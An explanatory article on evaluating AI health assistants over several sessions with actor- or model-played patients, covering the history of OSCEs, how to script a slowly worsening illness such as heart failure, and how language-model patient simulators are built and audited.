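# Testing AI health assistants over several sessions with simulated patients

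## How clinical exams with acted patients work, and why AI testers borrow them

An AI health assistant is a chat program, built on a large language model, that answers people's questions about symptoms, medicines and test results. Many users come back with the same complaint, and advice that was good for a new cough on Monday may be bad on Thursday if the cough has not gone. To test how an assistant handles this, researchers script an illness, have an actor or a second language model play the patient in several conversations spread over simulated days or weeks, and score the assistant against criteria that clinicians wrote beforehand. The method comes from medical schools, which have examined students with acted patients since the 1960s. Its main potential benefit for AI testing is exposing assistants that miss a patient who gets worse slowly, which a test of one question and one answer cannot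 do. Researchers have not yet established whether the method does this.

### The standardized patient

In 1963 Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, had Rose McWilliams play "Patty Dugger", a patient with multiple sclerosis and paralysed legs, for his third-year students. According to UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient*, Barrows had taught her to show the paralysis, blindness in one eye, the loss of some kinds of sensation but not others, and a Babinski sign in both feet (the big toe turns up when a doctor strokes the sole, which points to damage in the brain or spinal cord). She also learned to show the anxiety of the real patient on whom he had based the part. After each student left, she filled in a checklist of what had happened.

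Barrows got part of the idea for acted patients from a real patient he had selected for the neurology board examination. The patient told him afterwards that a hostile candidate had examined him roughly, so he had "fixed" the man by moving his Babinski sign from one foot to the other. If a patient could change his findings at will, a trained person could presumably keep them the same for every candidate, which would make the exam fair.

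Barrows and his colleague Stephen Abrahamson published the technique in 1964 under the name "programmed patient". Medical schools around the country complained to Barrows's dean, and hosts who invited him to lecture on neurology asked him to leave the actors out of it. The term "standardized patient" came later. ASPE (2014), the association of educators who train these performers, traces it to the years when schools began to use simulated patients to grade students as well as to teach them. Vu and Barrows (1994), in *Use of Standardized Patients in Clinical Assessments*, define a standardized patient as a real or simulated patient coached to present a problem accurately and in the same way to every examinee.

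### Stations, scripts and checklists

Gleeson (2026) recalls in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* that the final clinical test in British medical schools in the early 1970s consisted of one "long case" and a few "short cases" on the wards, and that examiners mostly tested physical examination and neglected history-taking. One student might get a textbook heart murmur and a mild examiner, while another got a baffling abdomen and a harsh examiner. Vu and Barrows add that many students assessed the same sick people in turn, and that the patient's chart often already contained the answers students were supposed to find.

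Ronald Harden and his colleagues in Glasgow and Dundee published an alternative in 1975. Every student went round the same 16 stations, each a fixed place with one task and a five-minute limit. The stations came in pairs. For example, a student took a history from a breathless patient at one station, then answered written questions at the next about what the patient had said. Students could not go back, so they could not use the questions as reminders of what to ask the patient. Gleeson, who worked with Harden in Dundee, coined the full name, objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), for a dissertation in 1977. Dundee used the format for its surgery finals that June, examining more than 100 students in one morning. The name first appeared in print in 1979.

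The student and the actor at a station receive different information. The student reads a few lines giving the setting, the patient's name and age, the complaint and the task. The actor has a script. *AI-Driven Objective Structured Clinical Examination Generation in Digital Health Education* (Zouakia, 2026) lists what French national guidelines expect in the script: an opening sentence, an identity and occupation, past illnesses, current medicines, symptoms, a state of mind, and an answer to everything on the examiner's list. The script also marks facts that the actor reveals only on certain conditions, usually that the student asks. Much of the test depends on these facts, because a patient who volunteered everything at the start would leave the student nothing to find out.

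The examiner has a checklist of visible or audible actions and marks each as done or not done. The French guidelines call for 10 to 15 items, each starting with a verb. One of Harden's early checklists, for examining the pulse and heart valves, included feeling the pulse at both wrists, counting it with a watch and sitting the patient up to listen. Some schools train the actor to fill in the list, which saves the cost of a doctor in the room. For a global rating, the examiner instead gives one judgement of the whole performance, on a scale that in Harden's case ran from "excellent" to "grossly inadequate".

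A panel makes most of the judgements behind a checklist in advance, when it writes the list, whereas a global rating depends on one person's judgement on the day of the exam. A student who rushes through every question without listening to the replies can get full marks on a checklist, while one who recognises the problem early and skips the irrelevant questions loses some. A global rating can correct both errors, but it can also be swayed by the student's charm and the examiner's mood. Harden's group used both methods at a station on heart disease and found a correlation of 0.62 between the scores (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one), so the two overlapped but were not interchangeable.

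Harden's group gave the OSCE to 33 students while 66 classmates sat the traditional exam. OSCE marks correlated at 0.63 with marks on a written paper, compared with 0.17 and 0.21 for the two groups that sat the traditional exam. This is decent evidence that the traditional marks contained a lot of luck. It is weaker evidence that the OSCE measured skill with patients, since half of Harden's stations consisted of written questions much like those in the paper. The format also didn't eliminate differences in strictness between examiners. *AI for Clinical Competency Assessment*, by Zhang, Daniels and colleagues, cites work in which these differences accounted for up to 29% of the variation in scores in some OSCEs. But the OSCE did ensure that every student met the same patient.

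### Where licensing bodies use it now

The United Kingdom still relies on the format. Doctors who trained abroad take a two-part test called PLAB, run by the General Medical Council (GMC), the national regulator. Part 1 is a written paper of 180 multiple-choice questions in three hours, according to the GMC's *A guide to the PLAB test*. Part 2 is an OSCE, which the GMC's *What is the PLAB 2 exam?* describes as 16 scenarios of eight minutes each. The GMC evidently considers both parts necessary. British medical schools can run their own clinical exams, which the GMC checks against national requirements. In *Medical Licensing Assessment (MLA)* (2024), the GMC approved the one at King's College London.

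From 2004, the United States licensing exam included a day of acted patients, with 12 encounters of 15 minutes each by Gleeson's account. The sponsors suspended this part in May 2020 because of COVID-19, and in January 2021 USMLE (2021), the licensing programme, announced that it would not return. The written and computer-based parts remain. American schools still run their own OSCEs, though an official of the American Academy of Family Physicians said in AAFP's *Sponsors End USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam* that their quality varied from school to school. Acted patients are close to universal in American medical teaching. The review *Standardized Patients in Medical Education* found that all but eight of 195 accredited campuses advertised them.

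### One reply, one conversation, several sessions

AI testing began with the equivalent of a written exam. A single-turn benchmark gives the assistant one message and scores its one reply (a turn is one message from either side). *MedPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) names MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA as typical. These are large sets of questions with fixed answers, the first two in the style of medical exams and the third about research abstracts. Language models can now match or beat physicians on written exam questions, so these sets do little to distinguish strong models.

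HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer to ordinary use. Each item is a realistic health conversation, and the assistant's free-text reply gains or loses points based on criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. Some items include several earlier turns, but these are written in advance and the assistant writes only the last one. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists HealthBench among the single-turn sets. Liang and colleagues sorted their own cases using the taxonomy of medical specialties from its companion, HealthBench Professional.

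Ruth, an invented 67-year-old patient, illustrates what each kind of test can reveal. She writes to an assistant that her ankles have been swollen in the evenings this week and that she feels tired, and asks whether she should worry.

In a single-turn test, the assistant receives only that message. A scorer can check whether the reply mentions the heart, the kidneys and the common medicines that cause swelling, names the signs that need urgent care, and makes sense to a layperson. This is a fair test of knowledge, but it cannot show whether the assistant would have asked Ruth the right questions and used her answers, because nobody is there to answer them.

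In a test of one conversation with many turns, Ruth, the simulated patient, follows a script. She had a heart attack four years ago and will mention it if the assistant asks about past illnesses. She now stops halfway up the stairs to catch her breath, and will say so if asked about her breathing. An assistant that lists heart failure as a possible cause but never asks about breathlessness would do well on a test of a single reply but badly on this one.

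In a test over several sessions, Ruth returns. A session is one conversation in a series between the same patient and the assistant, set hours, days or weeks apart in the story; medical papers often call it a visit. On day 1 the assistant tells Ruth to see her doctor soon, and she books an appointment. On day 5 her shoes are tight and she has gained a kilo. On day 9 she writes that the swelling is "about the same" and asks what she could take to help her sleep. If the assistant asks why she sleeps badly, she will explain that she has spent three nights in an armchair because she cannot breathe lying flat. The day 9 message on its own is a question about sleep, but together with days 1 and 5 it suggests that fluid is building up and her heart is not coping, and the appointment next week is now too late.

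Only this last version can reveal the failure that matters most to Ruth. A tester can see whether the assistant returns to the old complaint, whether it takes back its earlier advice, and on which day it escalates, meaning it tells her to get more urgent care. On day 9, one assistant could tell her to see a doctor that day while another with the same day 1 score recommends a sleeping tablet. Clinicians might well disagree about whether the assistant should already escalate on day 5, and they would have to settle that before the test.

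AI testers borrow from medical schools because standardized patient cases already come with a script, a patient who answers back and criteria from experts. Liang and colleagues converted 1,638 of these cases, from an open-access library of peer-reviewed teaching material, into a benchmark called MedSP1000, with language models playing the patients. The best of seven models, GPT-5.5, completed 60.4% of the items on the experts' checklists, and the best specialised medical model completed 40.0%. Newer models have since replaced these, and a share of checklist items is not a pass mark. The more durable finding is that good results on static question sets did not reliably carry over to the acted cases. Fajardo and colleagues also follow the medical-school procedure, but argue that human actors and expert scorers cost too much to use each time a developer changes a prompt. They also use language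 models as patients, in single conversations of at most 50 messages. Tests in which the patient returns are newer, and include Google's multi-visit study of its research system AMIE.

### When the examinee is an AI system

A student sits a station once, but testers can run an assistant through it as many times as they can pay for. Repeated runs are useful because the same model can handle the same patient differently each time. Fajardo and colleagues aimed for three conversations between each of nine models and each of 366 patients, and collected 7,097 in all. A student remembers the first visit when the second begins, whereas an assistant may start with the full earlier transcript, a short summary or nothing, depending on the product and its settings. Testers have to fix and report this choice because it changes what Ruth's day 9 session measures. An assistant with no record of day 1 can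 discover the trend only by asking her how she was last week. An assistant also cannot press a swollen ankle or listen to a chest, so Liang and colleagues add an "environment controller", a separate language model that supplies examination findings and test results when the assistant requests them. This suits an assistant working in a clinic. For one that talks to people at home, a closer match is the telephone station in the GMC's *A sample OSCE station*, where a role player phones in as James Horton, aged 45, with a pain in his head, and the candidate has eight minutes to assess and manage him by voice alone.

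## Writing an illness that unfolds over several sessions

An ordinary OSCE script describes a patient on one day. A script for several sessions must also specify what happens to her between them, including what she does about the advice she was given. Medical schools provide only partial models for this. In Harden's paired stations, the second task followed from the first, but no time passed for the patient. The teaching cases that Liang and colleagues turned into MedSP1000 come closer, because they can move through a series of clinical states, such as arrival, deterioration and response to treatment. But some are emergencies, such as an acute stroke, in which the decisive steps all happen within hours. Google's researchers went further with AMIE, whose patients return twice. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) for their *Nature* paper, they call the design a "multi-visit longitudinal variant"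 of the OSCE. They have published two of their scripts, which show how the method works and where it goes wrong.

### From a diagnosis to dated sessions

The writer first needs a condition that gets worse over days or weeks and that a person at home can notice and describe in a text chat. It should also have published advice on when to seek help, so that the clinicians who judge the case can settle any disagreements. For the AMIE study, clinicians in Canada and India wrote 100 cases of three visits each, 20 in each of five specialties. Every case had one true diagnosis and two matching British guidelines (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*). A dramatic disease is a poor choice. One *Nature* referee called the paper's example of a pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour that raises blood pressure, "really contrived" because its symptoms aren't usually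 so obvious.

The writer next sets out the true course of the illness in a table, with one row per session for what the disease is doing, what a scale or thermometer would read and what the patient feels. Some teams take this course from real records. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management*, built 20 simulated users from the records of hospital patients and had each of them chat with an assistant every day for 90 days. The diagnoses, medicines and laboratory values came from the records, and a language model turned them into casual first-person messages. This gives believable numbers in a believable order. But hospital records contain little about, say, two weeks at home in which a patient slowly got worse, so the writer still has to invent most of that period.

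The writer then divides the facts between the roles and between the sessions. Liang and colleagues made a separate packet for each of four roles: the assistant, the patient, the environment controller and the scorer. A language model copied the source material into every packet and then deleted what that role must not see. Because the model only deleted text, clinicians could trace each remaining sentence to the original. A further pass checked for leaks, such as a patient script that gave away an item on the scoring list. Testing over several sessions can cause another kind of leak, since a patient who has read the sheet for day 12 may hint at it on day 3. The simplest remedy is to give the patient one day's sheet at a time. The sheets must also be consistent with each other. For *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of what assistants remember about patients, medical annotators read the finished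 series of conversations and revised earlier ones when they found contradictions.

As in an OSCE script, the writer marks which facts the patient gives only when asked. These marks can be very specific. In a sample case from *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a Google project that trains assistants on simulated patients, Wendi, 33, reports that her lips have swollen overnight. If the assistant asks what medicines she takes, she answers "a blood pressure pill", and she names it only if asked. The name matters because one common class of blood pressure drugs can cause this swelling. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), testers can also have the patient hold back a relevant fact until late in the conversation. In a test of slow worsening, the trend is the most important fact to hold back, because a patient who opens with "it's worse every day" gives away what the assistant is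 supposed to work out.

The script needs to give the date of each session in the story, which can differ from the real date. The AMIE actors held their three chats about two days apart, depending on availability, while the story might put two weeks between them. Everyone had instructions to go by the story, but that works only if the assistant knows the story date. Without it, a model may guess or use the computer's clock. The date matters because a gain of two kilos over six days has a different medical meaning from the same gain over six months.

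Finally, before anyone runs an assistant, clinicians write down what it should do in each session. The AMIE cases had a reference plan for every visit, covering tests to do on the spot, tests to order and treatments to start. Such a plan is one good answer among several. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), the supplement to the *Nature* paper, makes the same point about the guidelines listed as correct, so it helps to write down acceptable alternatives too. A test in which the illness slowly worsens also needs a due session, the session by which the clinicians agree the assistant should have escalated. If they choose it after reading the transcripts, what the assistants did will influence their choice.

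### A published script: rheumatoid arthritis

One of the two AMIE scripts in *Detailed view of two sample scenarios* is for Oluwassen Odozor, a 53-year-old accountant in Nottingham with rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. The same actor played her twice, once with AMIE and once with a primary care physician. For each visit, the actor's sheet gives an opening line, her medicines, her worries and wishes, questions to ask the doctor, and a long block of information to share only if the doctor asks. On visit 1, her fingers and feet have hurt for four months, and she rates the pain at 6 out of 10. On visit 2, the pain has risen to 8, and blood tests and scans point to rheumatoid arthritis. On visit 3, with treatment, the pain is back to 6.

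One field covers what the patient did on her own if the previous visit "did not go as planned". Visit 2 is about test results, but the examinee may not have ordered any tests on visit 1. In that case, the writer suggests, "perhaps the patient went to the ER due to growing concern" and had the tests there. The results are therefore available on visit 2 whatever the examinee does on visit 1.

Neither AMIE nor the physician needed the detour, since both ordered blood tests and X-rays. The results also included an ultrasound scan that neither had ordered. Visit 3 caused a bigger problem, because the same field offers no detour there, only a note that this is a regular follow-up. The sheet lists Odozor's drugs as methotrexate, which slows the disease, prednisone, and a stronger dose of ibuprofen. AMIE had prescribed methotrexate at the same dose, but no prednisone, and its written plan was to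 stop the ibuprofen. The physician had named four possible drugs without choosing one. When the physician asked what she was taking, the actor listed the three drugs on the sheet and added that the physician had prescribed them. The physician kept her on them. AMIE never asked for a list, so the mismatch did not come up. Visit 3 should have shown how each examinee followed up its own treatment, but both were largely following up a treatment chosen by the scriptwriter.

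The patient sheets also contain smaller mistakes. On visit 2, Odozor has a line about keeping a pain diary "as you suggested", though neither examinee had suggested one. Her sheet for visit 3 repeats, word for word, the visit 1 line about dance classes getting harder, although her pain has eased. The actor sensibly told AMIE that dancing had become easier. None of the sheets gives the time between visits, so when the physician asked how long she had been on the drugs, the actor could answer only that she had started just after the last visit. Methotrexate takes several weeks to reach its full effect, so without a date the physician could not tell whether it was failing or still starting to work.

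This case would be a poor test of whether an examinee notices a patient getting worse, though it was not written for that purpose. Odozor opens visit 2 by saying the pain feels worse, and the test results arrive at the same time. The physician went straight to the results and never asked for a pain score.

The specialist ratings show a risk in leaving scorers to judge escalation. After each visit, AMIE and the physician each stated whether the patient needed a video call or an in-person appointment instead of text chat. On visit 1 both answered no, but the specialists rated AMIE's answer appropriate and the physician's inappropriate. On visit 2 AMIE answered no and the physician yes, and the specialists rated both answers appropriate. They may have taken the reasons for each answer into account, but ratings like these would be useless in a test of when the assistant escalates.

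### What the patient does with the advice

The hardest problem in writing these cases is deciding how much the assistant's advice should change what happens next, and the detour field is one solution. A script can ignore the advice, take a detour and then return to a set course, branch into different courses, or compute the patient's condition from what the assistant told her to do.

With a fixed course, the patient gets worse on schedule whatever the assistant says. Liang and colleagues chose this so that every model would face the same illness. Their environment controller releases the next clinical state only if the source material contains one. If a model orders something for which the source gives no result, the controller marks the request as unsupported instead of inventing a result. Differences in score then come from the assistants, not from chance differences in how the illness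 unfolds. The drawback is that good advice has no effect. If an assistant correctly sends the patient to a clinic on day 3, she still returns untreated on day 6, and the assistant will naturally ask how the appointment went. If the script has no reply, the actor has to improvise one, and different actors will improvise differently, which loses some of the comparability that the fixed course was meant to provide.

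A rejoining course uses a story to bring the patient back to where the script needs her by the next session. For example, she went to the emergency department by herself, or she rang the clinic and nobody called back. The story takes only a sentence or two per session, and all assistants still meet the same patient on the same days. It is also fairly realistic, because people often fail to get the care they seek. But the story has to cover treatment as well as tests, as Odozor's third visit shows. It also becomes less realistic with repetition, because a patient who tries to get help four times and fails each time is no longer an ordinary patient.

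In a branching course, the writer prepares different continuations, and the assistant's advice determines which one is used. The patient improves if she gets treatment and gets worse if she doesn't. This is fairer to an assistant that acts early, but it requires much more writing. Suppose a case has five sessions and the assistant either escalates or does not after each of the first four. A full tree needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 session sheets instead of five. If only the first escalation matters, the number falls to 15, with five for the untreated patient and ten for patients who began treatment after session 1, 2, 3 or 4. Branching also makes assistants harder to compare, because two assistants on different branches have met different patients, and their scores for session 5 no longer measure the same thing. A tester can still fairly compare the day on which each assistant first escalated,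 because all assistants that have not yet escalated are on the same branch.

A computed course replaces the prepared sheets with a rule or a model that updates the patient. Imagine a heart patient who gains half a kilo a day untreated and loses half a kilo a day on a higher dose of diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more water. If an assistant gets her treated on day 6, then by day 9 she weighs three kilos less than she would have without treatment. This is the most realistic design if the rule is right, because it can respond to advice that no scriptwriter foresaw, such as taking half the dose or stopping a second drug. But somebody has to show that the rule is right for every drug and dose an assistant might suggest, and any mistake in it becomes a mistake in the scores. The design also means that each assistant has a different patient from its first piece of advice onward. Liévin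 and colleagues point to recent work on generating how a patient's state evolves.

A rejoining course with an exit is probably the best compromise for testing whether an assistant catches slow decline. The patient stays on the common course as long as the assistant gives mild advice, and the case ends when the assistant sends her for care that would change the outcome.

### Ruth in five sessions

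A full example follows Ruth, the invented patient with the swollen ankles, a year later. She is now 68 and has been diagnosed with heart failure, meaning her heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in her body. She takes a diuretic every morning, writes her weight in a notebook, and has a routine clinic appointment on day 20. The table gives two versions of her next 12 days. She sends the same opening messages in both, but her condition worsens in one and stays the same in the other, the matched stable case.

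| Session | What Ruth writes in both versions | If asked: worsening case | If asked: stable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, day 0 | Her ankles are puffy in the evenings, as usual. Should she drink less? | 78.0 kg. The swelling goes overnight. She sleeps on two pillows, as she has for a year. | 78.0 kg. The rest is the same. |
| 2, day 3 | She is a bit tired. Could it be the tablets? | 78.7 kg. She now sits down after making the bed. | 78.6 kg. Her grandson is staying and gets up at five. |
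| 3, day 6 | Her ankles are still puffy in the evenings. Would support stockings help? | 79.6 kg. Some swelling remains at breakfast. She stops once on the stairs. | 78.1 kg. The swelling still goes overnight. She manages the stairs as usual. |
| 4, day 9 | She is sleeping badly. What could she take? | 81.1 kg. Her shins are swollen too. She needs a third pillow to breathe. | 78.7 kg. Only her ankles swell. She uses two pillows, and her grandson still gets up at five. |
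| 5, day 12 | She doesn't feel like cooking. What would make a light supper? | 82.3 kg. She is full after a few bites, sleeps in an armchair and gets breathless crossing the room. | 78.3 kg. She eats normally but is tired of cooking for two. |

Ruth never writes that she is getting worse. She gives her weight only if the assistant asks, and reads out earlier entries from the notebook if asked for them. Even an assistant with no memory of earlier sessions can therefore find the trend. If the assistant tells her to ring the heart failure nurse, she leaves a message and has heard nothing by the next session. If it tells her to see a clinician that day or to call an ambulance, she does so, and the case ends.

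The weights come close to the usual warning thresholds without making the problem obvious. The American Heart Association's *Self-Check Plan for HF Management* (2024) lists a gain of more than 2–3 pounds (0.9–1.4 kg) in 24 hours, or 5 pounds (2.3 kg) in a week, as a caution sign. Kaiser Permanente's *Heart Failure* (2026) tells patients to call their doctor at about the same figures. Other bodies use different thresholds. *Early Indication of Decompensated Heart Failure in Patients on Home-Telemonitoring* (Cuba Gyllensten, Bonomi and colleagues, 2016) gives the European threshold as 2 kg in three days, and the Heart Failure Society of America's as more than 2 pounds in a day or 4 pounds (1.8 kg) in a week. Canadian guidelines look for a gain of more than 1.5–2 kg in 24 hours, according to the review *Influential Factors in Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure Patients*. The European figure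 predates new guidelines, which the European Society of Cardiology's *Key takeaways* summarises, so a team testing in Europe should check the figure in the guidelines' section on self-care.

Ruth gains at most 1.5 kg between consecutive sessions, and the notebook entries for the days between never show an overnight gain of more than half a kilo. She therefore stays under all the daily thresholds and the European three-day one, even on day 12, when she is 4.3 kg heavier than at the start. On day 6 she has gained 1.6 kg in six days, which is below both American weekly limits, but on day 9 she exceeds both because she is 2.4 kg heavier than on day 3. An assistant applying these rules will miss the problem if it compares each weight only with the previous one, but will find it if it looks back two sessions.

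The due session is therefore session 4, on day 9, when the weekly weight gain coincides with Ruth needing a third pillow to breathe. By then the assistant should have told her to see or speak to a clinician the same day. In sessions 1 and 2, the reference plan is to answer her question, ask about weight and breathing, and keep the clinic date. Clinicians could disagree about session 3, on day 6. The American Heart Association counts increased swelling as a caution sign on its own, so some would want a call to the nurse that day, while others would ask Ruth to weigh herself daily and report back. The plan accepts both. If a real panel also disagreed about session 4, the writer would do better to change the case than to hold a vote, for instance by having Ruth wake up gasping the night before.

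Clinicians should not set the due session from weight alone, because weight gain is a poor warning sign of worsening heart failure. The review *The role of non-invasive devices for the telemonitoring of heart failure patients* traces another common threshold, 2 kg in 48 hours, more to consensus than to clinical evidence. Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues tested several rules on 91 patients who weighed themselves at home for an average of ten months. A gain of more than 2 kg in three days preceded only 13% of hospital admissions for worsening heart failure, and a gain of more than 5 pounds in a week preceded 20%. These figures are rough, because only 15 admissions had enough weight readings before them.

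Evidence on slower trends is mixed. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites home monitoring in which weight rose gradually over the month before an admission and further in the last week, much as Ruth's does. *Perceived symptoms as the primary indicators for 30-day heart failure readmission* found no association between weight changes and readmission. Ruth's course is therefore plausible but tidier than many real ones. A full set of cases should include patients whose breathing gets worse while their weight barely changes. It should also vary the due session, because otherwise an assistant could do well by always raising the alarm at the fourth visit.

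The stable case is there to detect assistants that send everyone to hospital. Such an assistant would get full marks on a test containing only worsening patients, but it would fail with the stable Ruth, whose reference plan is to keep the clinic date throughout. Her weight goes up and down by as much as 0.6 kg between sessions, because real weights fluctuate. One of two patients whose readings Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues plotted had large daily swings and little or no visible trend before an admission. The two Ruths' opening messages are identical, so an assistant that never asks about weight, swelling, breathing or sleep can't tell them apart, and any difference in how it treats them is due to chance.

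## Who plays the patient: human actors or language models

Someone has to play both versions of Ruth for every assistant under test, and cost usually decides whether that is a human actor or a language model. A team with 20 cases, each with a matched stable case, five sessions per patient and three runs of everything would need 600 conversations per assistant. At 15 minutes each, that is 150 hours of acting. Language models are far quicker. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that explain to patients leaving hospital what they should do at home, and ran each assistant with 320 simulated patients in about three hours on four or five data-centre chips. How much a tester gives up for this speed depends partly on how good human actors are, and they are less reliable than the word "standardized" suggests.

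### How closely actors keep to a script

*The Use of Standardized Patients in the Measurement of Clinical Competence* (Tamblyn, 1989) analysed videotapes of 839 encounters from student exams at the University of Manitoba and Southern Illinois University. Medical faculty listed the features each patient had to present, and raters marked whether the actor got each one right. Only 13 of the 89 actors reproduced their case accurately, though most of the others came close. Among the 49 actors in the 1987 exams, 26 scored 95% or higher, but seven scored below 75%.

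The actors got physical signs and emotions wrong on more than half of the occasions that raters could check, but did much better on the patient's history. The figures for signs and emotions rest on only 22 of the 250 items. About 40% of the errors were systematic, which Tamblyn attributed mainly to training, and the rest were random. Even actors who had trained together for the same case could differ in accuracy, and they volunteered different amounts of information. The figures are old, and none of the Manitoba volunteers in 1987 had played a patient before, so experienced actors today would probably do better.

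Students also tended to score higher with less accurate actors, possibly because an actor who forgets a complication makes the case easier. If so, inaccurate acting would inflate an assistant's scores as well as make them noisier.

Actors in a text chat don't have to fake reflexes or facial expressions, which is the hardest part of the job, but they have the new task of remembering on day 9 what they typed on day 3. They can also repair a bad script, as Odozor's did with the line about dance classes, though another actor might have read it out as written.

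### The parts of a patient simulator

A patient simulator is a language model with a long set of instructions, usually combined with other programs. The instructions start with a persona. Jang and colleagues gave each patient a level of education, a level of health literacy, a good or bad memory for their own medical history, and one of five personalities: neutral, anxious, distrustful, highly conscientious, or inclined to play symptoms down. *IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a test of assistants that look at photographs of skin, used eleven traits with three levels each. A patient with low patience, for example, gives brief replies and demands the main point.

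Personas make a test more varied, but they also change how hard it is. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 assistants the same medical cases with different patients. All 20 covered more of the expected questions with an informed, forthcoming patient than with a private one who was short of time. The average gap was 7 points out of 100, and the gap in facts obtained from the patient was 16 points. The two Ruths therefore need the same persona, and every assistant has to meet the same two Ruths.

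After the persona, the writer adds the facts and rules for when the patient reveals them. The case records in *Doctorina MedBench* keep the opening complaint in one field and the answers to later questions in another. Jang and colleagues instruct the model to answer only what the clinician asks. Xenochristou and colleagues also forbid the patient to mention actions outside the chat, such as calling a clinic. That works for a single conversation, but a returning patient has to report whether she made the call, so the writer would need to replace the ban with a list of what she did between sessions.

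A model told to withhold a fact can still reveal it, because the fact is in its prompt. A safer design keeps the fact out of the prompt until the assistant asks about it. A program reads each message from the assistant, works out which items on the day's sheet it asks about, and passes only those to the model playing the patient. The model then can't reveal Ruth's third pillow on day 9 unless the assistant asks about her sleep or breathing. The designer still has to decide which items to pass on when the assistant asks a vague question such as "anything else?"

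Measurements also need a source separate from the patient model. If the model makes up Ruth's notebook entries as it goes, the trend that the whole test depends on may be wrong. For a patient at home, a program can look up Ruth's weight in a table of dates and readings, without a full environment controller like the one in MedSP1000.

Jang and colleagues added a different kind of controller, a smaller language model that supervises the acting. It reads every message from the simulated patient, together with the patient's instructions, and checks for seven faults, including invented facts, repetition and drifting out of the role. If a fault is mild, the controller keeps the message and adds a correction to the instructions for the next one. If a fault is severe, it deletes the message and has the patient model try again, and it stops the session if two further attempts also fail. It never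 interferes with the assistant, because that would change what the test measures.

A patient who returns also needs a record of earlier sessions. *CPM-MultiAgent* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions one counselling simulator, AnnaAgent, whose memory spans several sessions. The simplest record is the full transcript, but transcripts get long. Four of Jang and colleagues' sessions failed because a single conversation exceeded the amount of text one small assistant could process. A short log is more manageable. It should list what the patient reported, what advice she took away and what she did about it.

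The advice a patient takes away can differ from the advice the assistant gave. To measure this, Jang and colleagues removed the medical facts from the patient model's instructions after each conversation and asked it six questions, such as which symptoms mean the patient should return to hospital. Even with the best assistant, the answers scored only 72%. A tester could store such answers in the log and have the patient act on them before the next session, so that a vague warning affects what the patient does.

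### Where simulators go wrong

In *AI-Simulated Clinical Consultations* (2025), Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play patients and parents in four children's cases from practice clinical exams (OSCEs) at the University of Leeds. Three consultants and three patient volunteers judged the model faithful to its role in 15 of 24 ratings. The volunteers judged it faithful more often (9 of 12) than the consultants did (6 of 12). The model dates from June 2023, so the types of fault the raters found are more useful than the scores.

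One fault was that the simulated patients volunteered too much. A simulated teenage girl who had harmed herself gave the whole story, including her reasons and regrets, as soon as the doctor asked what had happened. A real teenager would probably have hesitated. If Ruth mentions her third pillow as readily, the test will credit an assistant with noticing it even if the assistant would never have asked.

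The consultants also found the simulated patients easier to persuade than real ones. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that simulated patients can be too agreeable and may not react when a clinician communicates badly. Agreeableness could ruin a test over several sessions without anyone noticing. Suppose an assistant writes on day 9, "So the swelling is no worse?" In the script, the swelling has spread to Ruth's shins, but a compliant model agrees that it is no worse, and the assistant gives advice suited to a stable patient. Cai and colleagues guard against a related error with a separate model that reviews each change in the patient's emotions. It can reject a change if, for example, the patient feels better after being reassured but nobody has addressed her worry.

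The Leeds patients also sometimes repeated the doctor's jargon. A patient who complains of "orthopnoea", the medical word for breathlessness when lying flat, has already done part of the assistant's work of interpreting symptoms. The jargon can come from the case material, which clinicians usually wrote. Xenochristou and colleagues had a model rewrite each clinical description in everyday language before using it in the patient's scenario, so that a skin lesion might become a "weird brown splotch".

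None of these teams has measured contradictions between sessions, which are harder to study, because they all tested single conversations. Some contradictions are deliberately built into the simulation. Patients with poor recall in DischargeBench may change their story without realising it, and an auditor who doesn't know this will count realistic forgetting as an error. For a first test of slow worsening, it is simpler to give the patient a good memory. Other contradictions start in the case file, and a simulator that follows the file perfectly will repeat them. When Xenochristou and colleagues checked their 97 synthetic patient records, they had to fix 173 problems, including illnesses that began before the patient was born and medicines that conflicted with the patient's allergies.

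### What the audits found

The best figures on simulators leaving their role come from Jang and colleagues, who ran 12,800 sessions with eight assistants. Of these, 6.9% failed. A few reached the limit of 100 turns, but in 91% of the failures the supervising model stopped the session early. They attribute these early stops to the simulated patient. The patient's personality affected the failure rate far more than education, literacy or memory did. Sessions failed 16.9% of the time with distrustful patients, 10.0% with anxious ones and 2.2% with neutral ones.

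The patient model may not be the only cause of the failed sessions. Its instructions for distrustful patients include refusing questions that seem intrusive, so the supervisor may have stopped some sessions in which the model was playing the part correctly. The failure rate also varied with the assistant being tested, even though the simulator was the same. With distrustful patients, 26% of sessions failed for the smaller of two MedGemma models (Google's medical models) and 11% for the larger.

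These failures affected the results, because Jang and colleagues scored the sessions that stopped early along with the rest. After talking to GPT-5.5, the best of the assistants, neutral patients earned 80% of the marks on the six questions and distrustful patients earned 53%. About 16% of GPT-5.5's sessions with distrustful patients had failed. If all of those had scored zero and the rest had matched the neutral patients' average, the distrustful patients' score would still have been 67%. The failed sessions can therefore account for at most about half of the gap.

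The supervisor also missed some failures. A search for phrases such as "as an AI" found 358 sessions in which the patient revealed that it was an AI, 3% of those the supervisor passed as complete. The share was 7.6% in conversations with GPT-5.5 and about 1% with two other assistants. Two emergency physicians each talked to 48 of the patients and judged them convincing. They agreed at least 91% of the time that the patients fitted their personality, education, literacy, memory and medical history. But at a rate of 3%, the physicians would have seen only about three such lapses in 96 conversations. A small expert review can show that typical conversations are believable, but finding rare failures requires searching every transcript.

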